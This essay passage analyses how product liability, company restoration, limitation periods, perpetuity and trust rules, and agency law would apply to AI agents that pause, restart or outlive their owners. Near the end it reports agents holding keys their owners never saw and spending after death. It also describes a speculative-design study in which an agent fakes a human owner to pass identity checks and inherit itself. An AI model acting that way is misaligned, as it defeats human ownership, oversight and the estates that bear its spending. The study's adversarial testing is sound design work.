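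Even if AI agents became legal persons, they could not claim under the directive when a defective product damaged their files, because only natural persons can claim. But any legal person can be a manufacturer, including one that substantially modifies a product and puts it into service. An agent that rewrote its own instructions and went back to work for customers could then be both the defective product and the manufacturer liable for it.

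British law may move in the same direction. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, called the current regime "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI, in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). Its consultation *Product liability*, open until 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes to cover AI systems, extend the long-stop to 25 years for latent harm, and restart it after a substantial modification "by a producer". That last condition could settle the technician's case in the original developer's favour, depending on who counts as a producer. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, so an agent supplied in Britain in March 2027 would initially fall under the current rules.

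### A company struck off and restored

A dissolved company that a court later restores is the closest precedent for a legal person that stops and starts again. The British registrar of companies can strike a company off the register if it seems to have stopped doing business, for instance because nobody files its accounts, and the company then ceases to exist. This could easily happen to a company run by an AI agent, because a paused agent would not file the accounts.

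Under section 1012 of the UK's Companies Act, everything a company owned passes to the Crown when the company is dissolved, as *bona vacantia*, Latin for ownerless goods. This includes its bank balance, its copyrights and its claims against other people, but not property it held on trust for others. The Crown can sell the property or refuse it, as it may do with polluted land. If the company had owned an agent, the Crown would acquire its log and any other rights the company had in the software. If the agent kept running, it would be spending the Crown's money until the bank froze the account.

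People ask courts to restore dissolved companies to recover assets, pursue misconduct or let an injured person sue for damages, according to *Restoration to the register, the legislation*, the Insolvency Service's manual for officials. An applicant usually has six years from dissolution to apply, as TELFA, an alliance of European law firms, explains in its account of the 2006 reform. Section 1030 of the Companies Act 2006 lifts this limit for personal injury claims. Claimants often seek restoration in these cases because the company's old insurer would have to pay.

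Under the *Companies Act 2006*, restoration takes effect when the registrar receives the court's order, but section 1032 treats the company as "deemed to have continued in existence as if it had not been dissolved". A court therefore never has to ask whether the restored company is the same one, a question that would be hard to answer for a restarted agent. The company may not recover all its property, however. If the Crown has already sold a building, the buyer keeps it, and under section 1034 the Crown pays the company what it received, less its reasonable costs.

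If the company existed throughout, time limits also kept running, and a claim by or against it may have expired when nobody could have brought it. Section 1032(3) lets the court put everyone, as nearly as it can, in the position they would have been in without the dissolution. XXIV's *Corporate insolvency*, a case note from a set of barristers' chambers, describes one such order, called a limitation direction, under which the period of dissolution does not count towards the time limit. Section 1030 requires a court to consider this power before it refuses to restore a company on the ground that an injury claim would be too late.

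Suppose a supplier's invoice to an AI-run company falls due on 1 June 2028. English law gives the supplier six years to sue, until 1 June 2034. The company's agent stops in January 2029, the registrar dissolves the company on 1 June 2030, and a court restores it on 1 June 2035. The supplier is then a year too late, unless the court gives a limitation direction, which excludes the five years of dissolution from the six-year limit. Two years had run before the dissolution, so the direction would give the supplier four more years from the restoration, until 1 June 2039.

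Courts are careful with this power. In *Davy v Pickering* (2017), Mr Davy said that a company had given him negligent investment advice before it left the register. The ICLR's *Davy v Pickering and others*, a law report, records that a district judge restored the company but postponed the decision on directions. According to St John's Chambers' *Davy v Pickering 2017*, Mr Davy wanted the time limit to exclude the gap because he claimed to have lost the chance to sue while the company was dissolved. Kings Chambers' *Ben Harding writes for Counsel magazine* concludes from that case and *Hawkes* (2015) that a court will extend time only if the claimant would have sued but for the dissolution. The rule covers claims by the company as well as claims against it. In a case reported by BAILII, about a company that had bought the Little Chef chain of roadside restaurants, the applicants asked the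 court to suspend time for any claims that the company or its liquidator might have.

Under this test, the supplier and other creditors of an AI-run company would be much more likely to get an order than the company itself. The supplier could meet the test with a draft claim from 2031 and a lawyer's letter reporting that the company no longer existed. The company's agent had stopped before the dissolution and would not have sued anybody even if the company had stayed on the register, so the company lost its claims because of the pause. A liquidator could get the order only by showing that a human, such as a director or shareholder, would have brought the claim.

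If the agent stopped but the company stayed on the register, nobody could get a court to disregard the period of dissolution, because the company would not have been dissolved. The same would be true of an A-corp, a proposed kind of company owned by humans and run by AI agents, if the law treated it like any other company. It would be like the many dormant companies on the British register, which do no business but keep their property, owe their debts and can sue. Time limits on claims by and against them run as usual. A twelve-year pause would not end the company's legal existence as long as somebody filed the papers. If nobody did and the registrar dissolved the company in 2030, a restart in 2041 would come five years after the deadline for an ordinary application to restore it.

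### Children, people without capacity, and paused agents

In English law, section 28 of the Limitation Act 1980 delays the time limit for a claimant who, on the day the claim arises, is under 18 or lacks the mental capacity to conduct a lawsuit. Time starts only when that condition ends or the person dies. A five-year-old hit by a car has until their twenty-first birthday to sue, three years after coming of age. A parent can sue earlier on the child's behalf, but the child keeps the claim even if the parent does not.

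The protection does not stop a clock that is already running when an adult loses capacity. The ten-year long-stop for defective products is not suspended for children either. The EU directive leads to the same result, since national law may suspend the three-year period but not the ten-year one. A three-year-old injured in 2028 by a product from 2027 loses the claim under the directive in 2037, at age twelve, unless somebody sues before then.

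A paused agent is as unable to sue as a person in a coma. This has no legal effect while the law treats agents as things, because only the owner's capacity counts. If agents held claims of their own, a legislature could extend section 28 to them by adding a pause to its list of conditions. That would help an agent that suffered a loss while it was paused, for instance because somebody emptied its account. It would not help the agent with the forged map, because its claim arose before the pause.

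Extending the time limit for a paused agent, as the law can for a child, would be a mistake, mainly because a pause can be a choice. Whoever controlled the agent could switch it off until the defendant's witnesses had died, then restart it with its records intact. Nobody can prolong childhood to preserve a claim, and childhood ends on a known date. A pause may last for decades, and the defendant could not tell from outside whether the agent would ever return. The rule would be even harder to apply if a copy with the same memory up to the pause had kept running, because a court would have to decide whether the copy could have sued, and on whose behalf.

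German law offers a more suitable model. Under section 210 of the German Civil Code, if a person without full capacity has no legal representative, a limitation period running for or against that person cannot end until six months after they gain capacity or a representative. Applying this rule to agents with rights would mean that anyone registering an agent had to name a person who could sue and be sued on its behalf during a pause. Time would then run normally, as it does for a dormant company with a director. If the representative died or resigned, a claim could not expire until six months after a replacement took over.

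A pause should be treated separately when the agent has a claim against the developer that switched it off. The developer would benefit from every month of delay, and if it also held the agent's log, no representative could read it. In English law, section 32 of the Limitation Act already covers a similar wrong. If a defendant deliberately conceals a fact that the claimant needs, time does not start until the claimant discovers it or could with reasonable diligence have done so. A legislature could apply the same principle here and not count time in favour of a defendant who caused the pause. The limitation period would stay the same for everyone else the agent might sue, since they had no part in switching it off.

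## How long a trust may last when no human life measures it

A trust splits the ownership of property between a trustee, who holds the legal title and manages the property, and a beneficiary, who benefits from it and can sue the trustee for managing it badly. According to Biostasis, a website on cryonics, Crusaders were among the earliest users of trusts in England. They handed over their property before leaving because nobody at home could be sure whether they were still alive.

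A trustee could manage a paused agent's money, much as a representative could bring its claims. Today that money would belong to the agent's owner, who might want a trust to keep paying for the agent long after her death. Either way, there has to be a rule for how long the trust may last, and the traditional rule in England and America depends on when certain humans die.

### Lives in being plus 21 years

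English judges worked out the rule against perpetuities between about 1680 and 1833, mostly in disputes over family estates. Landowners wanted to decide who would own their land for generations ahead, and the judges wanted land to stay on the market. In the standard version, by the American scholar John Chipman Gray, an interest in property must vest, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the interest was created, whom lawyers call a life in being. According to the Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on the Rule Against Perpetuities and Cognate Rules* (2000), an interest vests only when it is certain who takes the property, that person has met any condition attached to the gift, and, in a gift to a group, the size of each share is fixed.

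Suppose the map dealer dies on 10 May 2040. Her will leaves her best maps in trust for her nephew Paul for the rest of his life, and then for the first of his children to qualify as a paper conservator. Paul has no children yet, so his is the only life that counts. If he dies on 3 June 2070, the 21 years run out on 3 June 2091. A daughter born in 2045 who qualifies in 2072 seems well inside the limit.

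Under the common law she gets nothing. Judges test the gift as of the day the dealer dies, and any possibility that it will vest too late makes it void from the start. In 2040 Paul could still have a child who qualifies in 2095. The dealer's lawyer could have saved the gift by adding that the child must qualify within 21 years of Paul's death.

Dukeminier and Krier, in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (2003), trace the period to fathers' worries about incompetent sons. A father could judge the relatives he knew, so the courts let his judgment bind them, but he could know nothing of people not yet born. The extra 21 years covered the childhood of the next generation.

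Lawyers soon found that they could measure a trust by the lives of people outside the family. In *Thellusson v. Woodford*, which began in 1798, the trust ran for the lives of nine young people, chosen partly because their family had a reputation for living long. Later wills used royal families, whose births and deaths are easy to look up, although Irish lawyers sometimes prefer the family of the politician Éamon de Valera. In the 1920s an English testator named every descendant of Queen Victoria alive at his death. There were about 120 of them, scattered across Europe after a war and a revolution, and nobody was certain whether any of the last Tsaritsa's children had survived. The court still upheld the trust, but it would have refused one measured by the lives of everyone in the world, which an earlier court had held void for uncertainty.

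If no human life has any bearing on the gift, the time limit is only the 21 years. The best-known example is a will that left property to those of the testator's descendants who were alive when his gravel pits ran out. The court struck the gift down in 1894 because the digging might have taken more than 21 years, even though the pits had run out within six years of his death. A gift in the dealer's will to "whichever map museum is open when my agent finally stops running" would fail for the same reason. On the day she died, nobody could rule out that the agent would still be running when the 21 years ended on 10 May 2061.

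### Dogs, tortoises and software

The obvious way around this would be to count the agent's own life. An Irish court rejected a similar proposal in *Re Kelly* (1932), in which a man had left money for his dogs, with whatever remained going to someone else after the last dog died. *Understanding the Measuring Life in the Rule Against Perpetuities*, a 1974 note in the Washington University Law Quarterly, quotes the judgment at length. The judge held that "lives" meant human lives, and admitted that this ruled out even a single butterfly's. If dogs counted, he reasoned, testators could also use carp or tortoises that might live for more than a century. The man's lawyers replied that no dog would outlive its master by 21 years, but the judge refused to inquire into a dog's life expectancy.

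According to the 1974 note, the judge invalidated the trust, but according to a list of cases at the Animal Legal & Historical Center, he allowed it for 21 years. Both could be right if he struck out the gift of the leftover money and let the spending on the dogs continue for that time.

His argument about tortoises is stronger for software. A tortoise will die, and a biologist could estimate when. An agent has no natural lifespan, and the people who decide when it ends may have an interest in the date. A trustee who earns a yearly fee can do little to prolong Paul's life, but could easily keep a measuring agent running, or store its files and claim that it was only paused. The note suggests that courts could have accepted pets and farm animals and excluded long-lived species. Courts could not draw a comparable line between agents, because the same files can last a month or a century depending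 on who pays for the storage.

Making agents legal persons would not change the answer. In *Fitchie v. Brown* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that a corporation could not be a measuring life, presumably because it may never end. But a Maryland court accepted an enslaved person as one in 1834, when the law treated that person as property. The judges needed somebody who would certainly die, regardless of legal status.

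### Beneficiaries in cold storage

The closest existing parallel to a paused beneficiary is a customer of a cryonics company, which stores bodies, or only heads, at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) reported that about 500 people were frozen and that, by one estimate, about 5,500 were planning to be. Some set up a revival trust to keep their money until they can spend it again. The law regards frozen people as dead, and a dead person cannot be a beneficiary, so lawyers have had to look for another legal basis for these trusts.

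Levenberg (2011) went through the possibilities in *Reasoning from the Unborn to the Undead*, a talk he gave as a law student. His favourite starts from *Davis v. Davis*, a Tennessee divorce case in which the couple disagreed about their frozen embryos. The court placed the embryos in an interim category between persons and property because of their potential for human life. Levenberg argued that if a frozen adult had the same legal status, they could be the only beneficiary of a trust, as a child in the womb can, with a guardian to defend their interest in court. He doubted that judges would agree, because they would have to find a potential for life in a legally dead body when no frozen adult has ever been revived.

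Levenberg thought it more promising to treat the frozen person like a child not yet conceived. Trusts for future grandchildren are common, and a court can appoint someone to represent them. But such a beneficiary cannot be the only one, so living people would share the fund and could draw on it or challenge the trust. They would point out that children are born all the time but no frozen person has ever been revived. He replied that the challenger bears the burden of proof, since courts carry out the wishes of whoever made the trust unless those wishes are impossible or against public policy.

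A founder could also set up an ordinary trust for descendants, in a state that allows very long trusts, and provide that it ends if the founder returns. No court would have to consider this unusual clause until that happened. But in the meantime the founder would have no representative, and the descendants might spend everything.

Levenberg's remaining idea was a trust for a purpose, with no beneficiary. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan legally counts as a cemetery, so a trust could maintain the storage vessel as if it were a grave and give the person any remaining money on revival. Courts would allow only a reasonable sum, perhaps $100,000 but certainly not a billion. A charitable trust could be much larger and last forever, but it normally may not also serve a private purpose.

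The objection that revival is speculative doesn't apply to agents, since engineers restart stopped agents every day. The harder problem would be to establish which restarted agent, if any, was the founder, because anyone with the files could start several instances, each with the founder's memories and each able to claim the money. Lawyers disagree about identity even in cryonics, where there is only one body. Mark House, who works with the cryonics company Alcor, regards the revived person as legally a new person, partly because he thinks people cannot be beneficiaries of their own trusts. Peggy Hoyt, a Florida estate planner, regards them as the same person.

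The two lawyers also name different beneficiaries. House, who estimates that he has worked with about 100 people planning to be frozen, makes the revived person the only beneficiary. Hoyt adds relatives or the cryonics company so that somebody is entitled to money in the meantime. Levenberg thought courts were more likely to accept a trust of this kind. Hoyt asks clients to define revival in writing. Some insist on having their full memory, while others would accept a clone or an upload of their brain to a computer. Greenleaf Trust, a trust company, also describes revival from "mind files" as well as from bodies. House gives the decision about revival to a trust protector, a person or body with power to amend the trust, and has been working with Alcor on committees whose members would change over the years.

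A trust for a paused agent would need the same clause, with a protector to decide whether a newer model reading the old agent's log counts as the agent's return. Nobody knows how a court would treat that decision. Lawyers will write a revival trust for roughly $5,000 to $15,000, according to Next Avenue, but no one has been revived, so no judge has had to review a protector's decision.

Frozen embryos may test the rule sooner. In *LePage* (2024), the Supreme Court of Alabama held that embryos frozen in a laboratory are children under the state's wrongful death law. If probate courts took the same view, an embryo could be a life in being while frozen for decades, and a trust measured by its life could last far longer than anyone intended. *The Dead Hand and Frozen Lives* (2026), a note in the Fordham Law Review, proposes to treat a child born alive as having been alive from ten days before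 implantation in the womb, so that the years in storage would not count. A legislature could similarly date a restarted software agent from its restart, at least for trust law, so that nobody could extend a trust by leaving the agent's files on a disk.

### Fixed periods and perpetual trusts

Critics of the old rule complained that it destroyed sensible gifts because of absurd possibilities, such as an eighty-year-old woman having another baby. In 1947 Pennsylvania began to judge gifts by what actually happened, an approach called "wait and see". In the 1980s the drafters of a uniform act for the American states combined this approach with a fixed period of 90 years. Under their act a gift is good if it satisfies the old rule or vests within 90 years. If it does neither, a court rewrites it to come as close as possible to the giver's plan. The drafters chose 90 years because it was roughly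 the average period that wait and see would have allowed with real lives, and a fixed number of years is easier to apply than a period that depends on when a group of strangers die.

In England, trusts taking effect since 6 April 2010 have a single perpetuity period of 125 years, whatever the trust document provides (Watt 2016, *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*). The Law Commission chose 125 years because it was probably the longest period a lawyer could get by tying a trust to the lives of a royal family's members. Trustees of many older trusts may switch to a 100-year period if they cannot reasonably find out whether the people whose lives set the original period are still alive.

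Under either statute, the dealer's gift to a map museum no longer fails from the start, and nobody has to decide what counts as an agent's death until the agent has stopped or the time is up. A fixed period therefore suits software much better than the old rule did. But Dukeminier and Krier call 90 "a number and not a principle". The lives in the old rule marked the limits of what the giver could know about the family. Once legislators had replaced them with a figure, they had no obvious reason to prefer that figure to a larger one. Washington State went to 150 years in 2001. Florida chose 360 around the same time and has since moved to 1,000, and Arizona allows 500.

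Other states dropped the limit for many trusts. Dukeminier and Krier counted at least seventeen American jurisdictions that had done so by 2003, and they attribute the change to a federal tax on transfers that skip a generation. Wealthy families could shelter a fund from the tax for as long as the trust lasted, and states competed for the trust business. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, most states have abolished the rule or weakened it so much that trusts can last almost indefinitely.

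Dobris, in *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities* (2000), asked why so few people minded the rule's decline, and whether economic elites were using a prosperous moment to secure their position for ever. He attributed the lack of concern partly to people having got used to perpetual companies, charities and university endowments. The comparison with companies is imperfect, because shareholders can sell their shares and a badly run company usually loses its business to a better one, while a trust can keep the same assets under the same instructions. The Irish Law Reform Commission also recommended abolishing the rule, partly because good lawyers could avoid it so easily, but it wanted courts to have power to vary old trusts whose terms no longer made sense.

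Concentration of wealth would be a greater problem with a paused agent than with a family, because descendants multiply, quarrel and spend. Suppose the dealer's fund is $500,000, the least that House accepts from a client, because fees would drain a smaller one. If the agent stays paused and the trustee spends nothing on it, the fund would grow as follows at 4% a year after inflation, fees and tax.

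| Rule | Last day for a gift to vest if the dealer dies on 10 May 2040 | Fund on that day, in 2040 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Common law, no human life available | 10 May 2061 | $1.1 million |
| US uniform act, 90 years | 10 May 2130 | $17 million |
| England, 125 years | 10 May 2165 | $67 million |
| Washington State, 150 years | 10 May 2190 | $179 million |

Over Arizona's 500 years the same sum would grow to about $164 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year, so no fund could grow at that rate for so long. Taxes may also rise, and trustees may steal or make bad decisions. Levenberg saw a social benefit in holding money for a future owner, because banks would lend it out and it would not pile up in one family over the generations. The point about lending is fair, but the money would still pile up for a single claimant who might never arrive.

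### Trusts with a purpose and no beneficiary

The dealer may simply want the money to pay for the agent, rather than wait for anyone. That would be a purpose trust, which English courts have resisted since *Morice v. Bishop of Durham* (1804). In that case, a woman left the rest of her estate to the bishop for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he thought best, and the court refused to enforce the gift. Jamieson, in *On Charity's Edge* (1987), quotes the court's reason, that every trust needs "somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance". Without such a person, the bishop could have spent the money on himself and nobody would have had the right to complain.

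Charities escape this objection because the Attorney-General can sue on the public's behalf, and they may last for ever. The woman's gift failed because benevolence is wider than charity in the legal sense. Apart from charities, judges allowed a few exceptions that they themselves called anomalous, mostly for looking after graves and particular animals. In *Re Dean* (1889) an English court upheld a trust of up to fifty years for a man's horses, ponies and hounds, without discussing perpetuities. American judges, by contrast, usually refused to enforce gifts to pets, according to *Pet Animals*, an article on providing for animals after their owners die, because the measuring life was not human or because no human beneficiary could go to court. At best the trustee could choose between carrying out the owner's wishes and giving up the money.

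American legislatures have since allowed trusts for pets. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law in force in most states, a trust can provide for an animal that was alive during the owner's lifetime, and it ends when the animal dies. The code also allows trusts for other purposes without a beneficiary, but normally for no more than 21 years. A court can appoint someone to enforce either kind.

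The time limit on purpose trusts is separate from the rule against perpetuities, so abolishing one does not abolish the other. That rule limits how long a gift may take to vest, while the limit on purpose trusts restricts how long the trust itself may continue, since no beneficiary's interest will ever vest. England's 125-year perpetuity period does not apply to purpose trusts, because the 2009 Act left the old limit on them unchanged. Such a trust must still end within the common-law period.

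Some jurisdictions allow a trust to have no beneficiary and no time limit. In 2019 the law professor Thomas Simmons used the case of the baseball player Ted Williams, whose head is in cryonic storage, to work out what a cryonically frozen person would need. According to Gerry Beyer's review for Jotwell, Simmons proposed a purpose trust that would own the body, be a party to the storage contract, sue the company if it let the body thaw, and decide when to attempt a revival. Instead of a beneficiary, the trust would have an enforcer, a person with a legal duty to hold the trustee to its obligations. Simmons thought the Cayman Islands and South Dakota were the best places for it because both allow such a trust to last indefinitely.

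### A trust to keep an agent running

Suppose the dealer's will leaves the $500,000 to a trust company "to keep my agent running". If this costs $20,000 a year and the fund earns 4% after inflation, the money never runs out. No death would end this trust, whereas a trust for her dog would end when the dog died.

An English court would probably refuse to uphold the trust. The agent is a thing, so it cannot be the beneficiary. Courts have made exceptions for purposes such as the care of graves and animals, but judges regard these exceptions as mistakes and have been unwilling to add to them. If the agent offered the public free advice on old maps, the dealer's lawyers could argue that the trust was charitable because it advanced education. In 1931 an English judge held that the upkeep of London Zoo was charitable on that ground, and observed that even a child's elephant ride might be educational.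 A trust that preserved retired models for researchers would have a stronger case, but a trust whose agent went on trading maps for the dealer's family would have no claim to be charitable.

In a state that has adopted the Uniform Trust Code, the trust would be valid but normally unenforceable after 10 May 2061. Where courts accept a purpose trust and apply the traditional common-law limit, the dealer might make the trust last longer by tying its length to someone's life. If she named a great-nephew who was one year old in 2040, and he died in 2125, the trust could continue until 2146, 21 years after his death. The agent's funding would then depend on how long he lived, even though he had perhaps never used the agent. In South Dakota or the Cayman Islands, she could leave out an end date.

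The trustee would soon have to work out what the purpose meant. Anthropic retired the dealer's original model in 2026, and no trust can oblige a developer to keep serving a model. Paying for a newer model that works from the old agent's log may or may not count as keeping "my agent" running. The dealer's heirs, who would get the money if the purpose had become impossible, would argue that it did not count, and the enforcer would have to support or challenge the trustee's choice. Enforcers also die, so the will would need a way to replace them, like the rotating committees that House has discussed with Alcor.

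Legislatures should keep a fixed limit on trusts for AI agents, even if they have abolished the limit for family trusts. In a long family trust, the safeguard is usually that living beneficiaries can ask a court to change terms that have become pointless. When the trust is for an agent, the only people with an interest in its terms are the heirs, who want the trust to fail, and the trustee, who earns fees for as long as it continues. A term of 21 years, which a court could renew if people were still using the agent, would keep money from staying in trust long after it had stopped being useful. Nobody would have to decide when software dies.

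If agents could hold rights, the dealer would not need a purpose trust. She could make the agent the beneficiary, and its interest would vest on the day she died, so the rule against perpetuities would not invalidate the gift however long the agent lasted. The rule would matter if she attached a condition. A gift to the agent "if anyone restarts it" could take effect in England up to 125 years later, but would be void under the old common law unless the restart had to happen within 21 years or within some human lifetime.

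If the dealer left the fund "to my agent and all its copies in equal shares", nobody could calculate a share while someone might still make another copy. At common law, a gift to a group fails for everyone if any member's share might vest too late. Judges have usually rescued such gifts by closing the group as soon as one member is entitled to a share, a practice that dates from a 1791 case. The agent and any copies that existed when the dealer died would then divide the money, and later copies would get nothing. But if her will expressly included copies "whenever made", the group could not close, and even the original agent would lose its share.

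## When the owner dies and the agent keeps running

When a person dies, anyone acting for them loses the authority to do so. A lawyer cannot keep signing contracts for a dead client, and a broker cannot keep buying shares. Lawyers and brokers usually stop when they hear of the death, but a software agent runs until somebody switches it off or its account runs out of money. The map dealer could prepare for this with a trust, but many people die without even making a will.

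### The ordinary rule, and what notice means for software

Courts used to apply the rule strictly. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, Weber had authorised Hartwig to act for him under a power of attorney, and Hartwig made a deal with Bridgman after Weber had died. The court held that the deal was void and did not bind Weber's estate, even though Bridgman had not heard of the death. The second Restatement of Agency, quoted in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, kept this rule with some exceptions.

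The third Restatement changed this rule. Under section 3.07, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only when the agent has notice of it. The authority also ends with respect to another party to a deal once that party has notice. Section 3.11 protects people who have not heard of the death. An agent without actual authority may still have apparent authority, meaning the principal's conduct led others reasonably to believe that the agent could act. Apparent authority ends only when that belief stops being reasonable.

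Several states have similar statutes. Under section 4304 of the California Probate Code, a deal made in good faith under a power of attorney, without actual knowledge of the death, binds the dead person's successors. Arizona's section 14-5504 has the same rule for durable powers, which continue if the principal loses mental capacity. In Montana, death ends the agency "as to every person having notice" (Montana Code Annotated, *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest*, 2023).

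Strictly, none of this applies to the map dealer's software, which is not an agent in the legal sense. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the Restatement's main drafter, compares a trading program to a typewriter or a fax machine. But a typewriter stops when the typist dies, so the comparison does not settle what happens when software keeps making offers. In American contract law, an offer normally lapses when the person who made it dies, even if nobody has told the other side. A court that treated the agent purely as a tool might therefore hold that none of its offers after the death could become a contract, which would bring back the rule in *Weber*. A court would do better to borrow the notice rule, because sellers who deal with software need protection at least as much as Bridgman did.

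A court would have to decide when software has notice of its owner's death. Under the Restatement, people have notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty. Suppose the owner's nephew emails the agent to say that she has died. The agent could have notice when the email arrives, when the system feeds it to the model, or even earlier, if its search tool would have found the obituary.

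The Uniform Commercial Code has a useful test for organisations, which, like agents, can receive news in one place and act on it in another. Notice counts for a transaction when it reaches the individual handling that transaction, or when it would have reached them if the organisation had taken reasonable care. A court could apply this test to an agent by reading its log. An owner could not then avoid notice by setting up an agent that never read its messages, and an email to the Chicago agent would count as notice to the European copy if a careful owner would have arranged to pass it on.

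Even with a good test, software would differ from a human agent, who has a strong reason to stop after receiving notice because people who act without authority can be personally liable to the other side. In the English case *Yonge v. Toynbee* (1910), solicitors kept defending a lawsuit for a client who, unknown to them, had become insane, and the court made them pay the opponent's costs. The dealer's agent has no money of its own, so if it trades without authority, the loss must fall on the estate or on the people it traded with.

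### Nineteen days of trading

Suppose the map dealer dies on 1 June 2028, while the copy is still buying for her in Europe. A few fellow dealers attend her funeral on 8 June, and Paul emails the agent on 14 June. Her executor, the person who collects her property, pays her debts and distributes the rest, has the agent switched off on 20 June. The agent makes four purchases around this time and overpays for each. The table assumes that American law governs all four and that the court treats the software as it would a human agent.

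| Purchase | Who had heard of the death | Strict rule in *Weber* | Third Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May: atlas for €4,000, worth €3,000 | Nobody, as she was alive | Binds the estate | Binds the estate |
| 3 June: sea chart for €10,000, worth €7,000 | Neither the agent nor the seller | Does not bind it | Binds the estate |
| 10 June: globe for €5,000, worth €4,000 | The seller, who was at the funeral | Does not bind it | Does not bind it |
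| 16 June: town plan for €6,000, worth €4,000 | The agent, through Paul's email | Does not bind it | Probably binds the estate |

The atlas is the simplest case because the agent completed the purchase while the dealer was alive. A Michigan court held in *In re Capuzzi Estate* that a principal's death does not revoke what an agent has already completed, so the estate must pay even if the invoice falls due on 5 June.

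The seller of the town plan would have to rely on apparent authority. Two years of purchases in the dealer's name, all paid for, should be enough to establish it, but an email address alone would not be. DeMott describes a case in which a man used an address with another company's domain name to order old railway cars for scrap. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the court refused to hold the company liable, because otherwise any night watchman with a company address could bind it to the same contracts as the president could.

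Under the strict rule, the estate bears €1,000 of the €7,000 that the agent overpaid, and the sellers lose bargains worth €6,000. Under the third Restatement, the figures are reversed. The heirs did nothing wrong, but the dealer chose software that would not stop when she died, and she could have arranged for someone to watch it. The strict rule also lets an executor choose which deals to keep. In states that follow the Uniform Probate Code, an executor may accept acts that others did for the estate if an executor could properly have done them. If courts extended this to software, the estate could keep every good deal the agent made after 1 June and refuse every bad one.

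The legal position changes once the executor takes control of the agent and lets it keep running. Executors who carry on a dead person's business are generally personally liable for the new contracts, although they can often recover the money from the estate if the will allowed the business to continue.

European courts might apply a different default. Under section 672 of the German Civil Code, a person's instructions to someone acting for them are presumed to survive the person's death, though the heirs can cancel them. In France, an agent must finish business already begun when the person they act for dies, if delay would be dangerous. The German rule is convenient for counterparties, but the heirs can cancel only what they know about.

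### Accounts, files and keys

For an ordinary bank account, the executor sends the bank the grant of probate, the court document that confirms the executor's authority. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, notes that many digital assets are more complicated and suggests making an inventory of them. The inventory should include any agent and every account it can spend from. Freezing the agent's money is usually the quickest way to stop it from trading, but the executor should leave its log intact because it records which deals the agent made and when it received news of the death.

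In most American states, the executor can also use the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. The Alabama Legislature's *SB164* (2016), a bill to adopt it, extended an executor's traditional power over physical property to computer files, web domains and virtual currency. It also set out how a company holding such assets must disclose them, and restricted access to private messages unless the owner had consented. The Rhode Island Legislature's *H 5778* (2019) defines "information" to include software and databases, which would seem to cover an agent's instructions and memory files. An owner can use an "online tool", a setting in which users state who may see their data, to leave directions that override the will.

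The act mostly covers disclosure. An executor can ask the provider to close the account, but the uniform text gives the provider up to 60 days to comply. If the dealer's executor had relied on the act from the day of the death, the agent could have traded until the end of July. In England, the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that something can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a right that its owner could enforce in court. This helps show that a crypto holding belongs to the estate, but it does not give the executor the password. King, in *What testators and executors need to know*, advises owners to update their wills often, because their digital holdings can change quickly, and advises executors to get training.

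Cryptocurrency is harder still, because whoever has the private key, a secret number that authorises payments, controls the money. The uniform act may be of little help with an exchange account or a wallet kept on a device, according to *estate administration of cryptocurrencies*, a guide by the law firm Withers from when 46 states had adopted some version of the act. If no one can find the key, the money is probably unrecoverable, estate lawyer Karin Prangley warns in the ACTEC Foundation's *Cryptocurrency in Estate Planning* (2025).

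An agent can also hold a key that its owner has never seen. Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot read. An agent running there can generate its own key and use it to buy computing power from suppliers that accept cryptocurrency and require no account. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, runs agents with their own wallets, which issue digital tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. Money behind a lost key stays where it is, but an agent with the only key can keep spending after its owner dies. The money legally belongs to the estate, but the executor has no one to claim it from.

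### Two fictional standards

Two papers from August 2026 explore this situation through speculative design, in which designers build objects from an imagined future to see what problems they would cause. Both center on technical standards for Ethereum, a public blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger that thousands of independent computers keep synchronized, and no single operator can undo its entries or stop a program running on it.

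*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) presents a standard, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Once the owner's death is proved, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few of them vote, the agent passes to a common pool, much as the property of a dissolved company passes to the Crown. The same rules apply if the owner loses the key or is an online organisation whose members have stopped voting.

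The designers then tested their own standard by playing both attacker and defender, with help from large language models. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. Someone with a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the profits. Worst of all, a contract that transfers a valuable agent when its owner dies gives the heir a reason to kill the owner. The designers added more witnesses, a period for objections and a delay before transfer, but found that each repair brought back an institution, such as a notary or a court, that blockchains were meant to make unnecessary. In the last round, the agent invents a human owner, hires people to pass the identity checks, and inherits itself.

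A rule that every agent must have a human owner is only as effective as the check that the owner exists. A game played with language models can reveal this weakness, but not how likely any of these attacks is. On an open blockchain, compliance with the rule would also be voluntary.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) proposes the second design, in which the agent starts work only after the death. A living person would sign instructions and set aside money and memories, and their death would create a new agent to follow the instructions indefinitely. The agent would normally spend only the income from its fund, and nobody could stop it except in ways the dead person had approved. Hu and Long built a website where an AI interviewer helps visitors draft such a will and test it in a simulation. One participant wanted the agent to go on retouching their social media photos for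 ever. Another wanted it to greet the grandchildren at Qingming, the Chinese festival for honouring ancestors, and to fund itself with the cryptocurrency they sent as offerings. Hu and Long have activated none of these wills and report only a few early observations, so the project is better evidence of what people want than of whether the agents would work.

Current law would prevent such a will from running for ever, because software cannot be an executor or own the fund, and a trust for a purpose usually has a time limit. Hu and Long recognise that human executors also have an advantage, since they can disobey. Franz Kafka told his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. A faithful agent would have done so, but Brod refused, which is why we can read *The Trial*.
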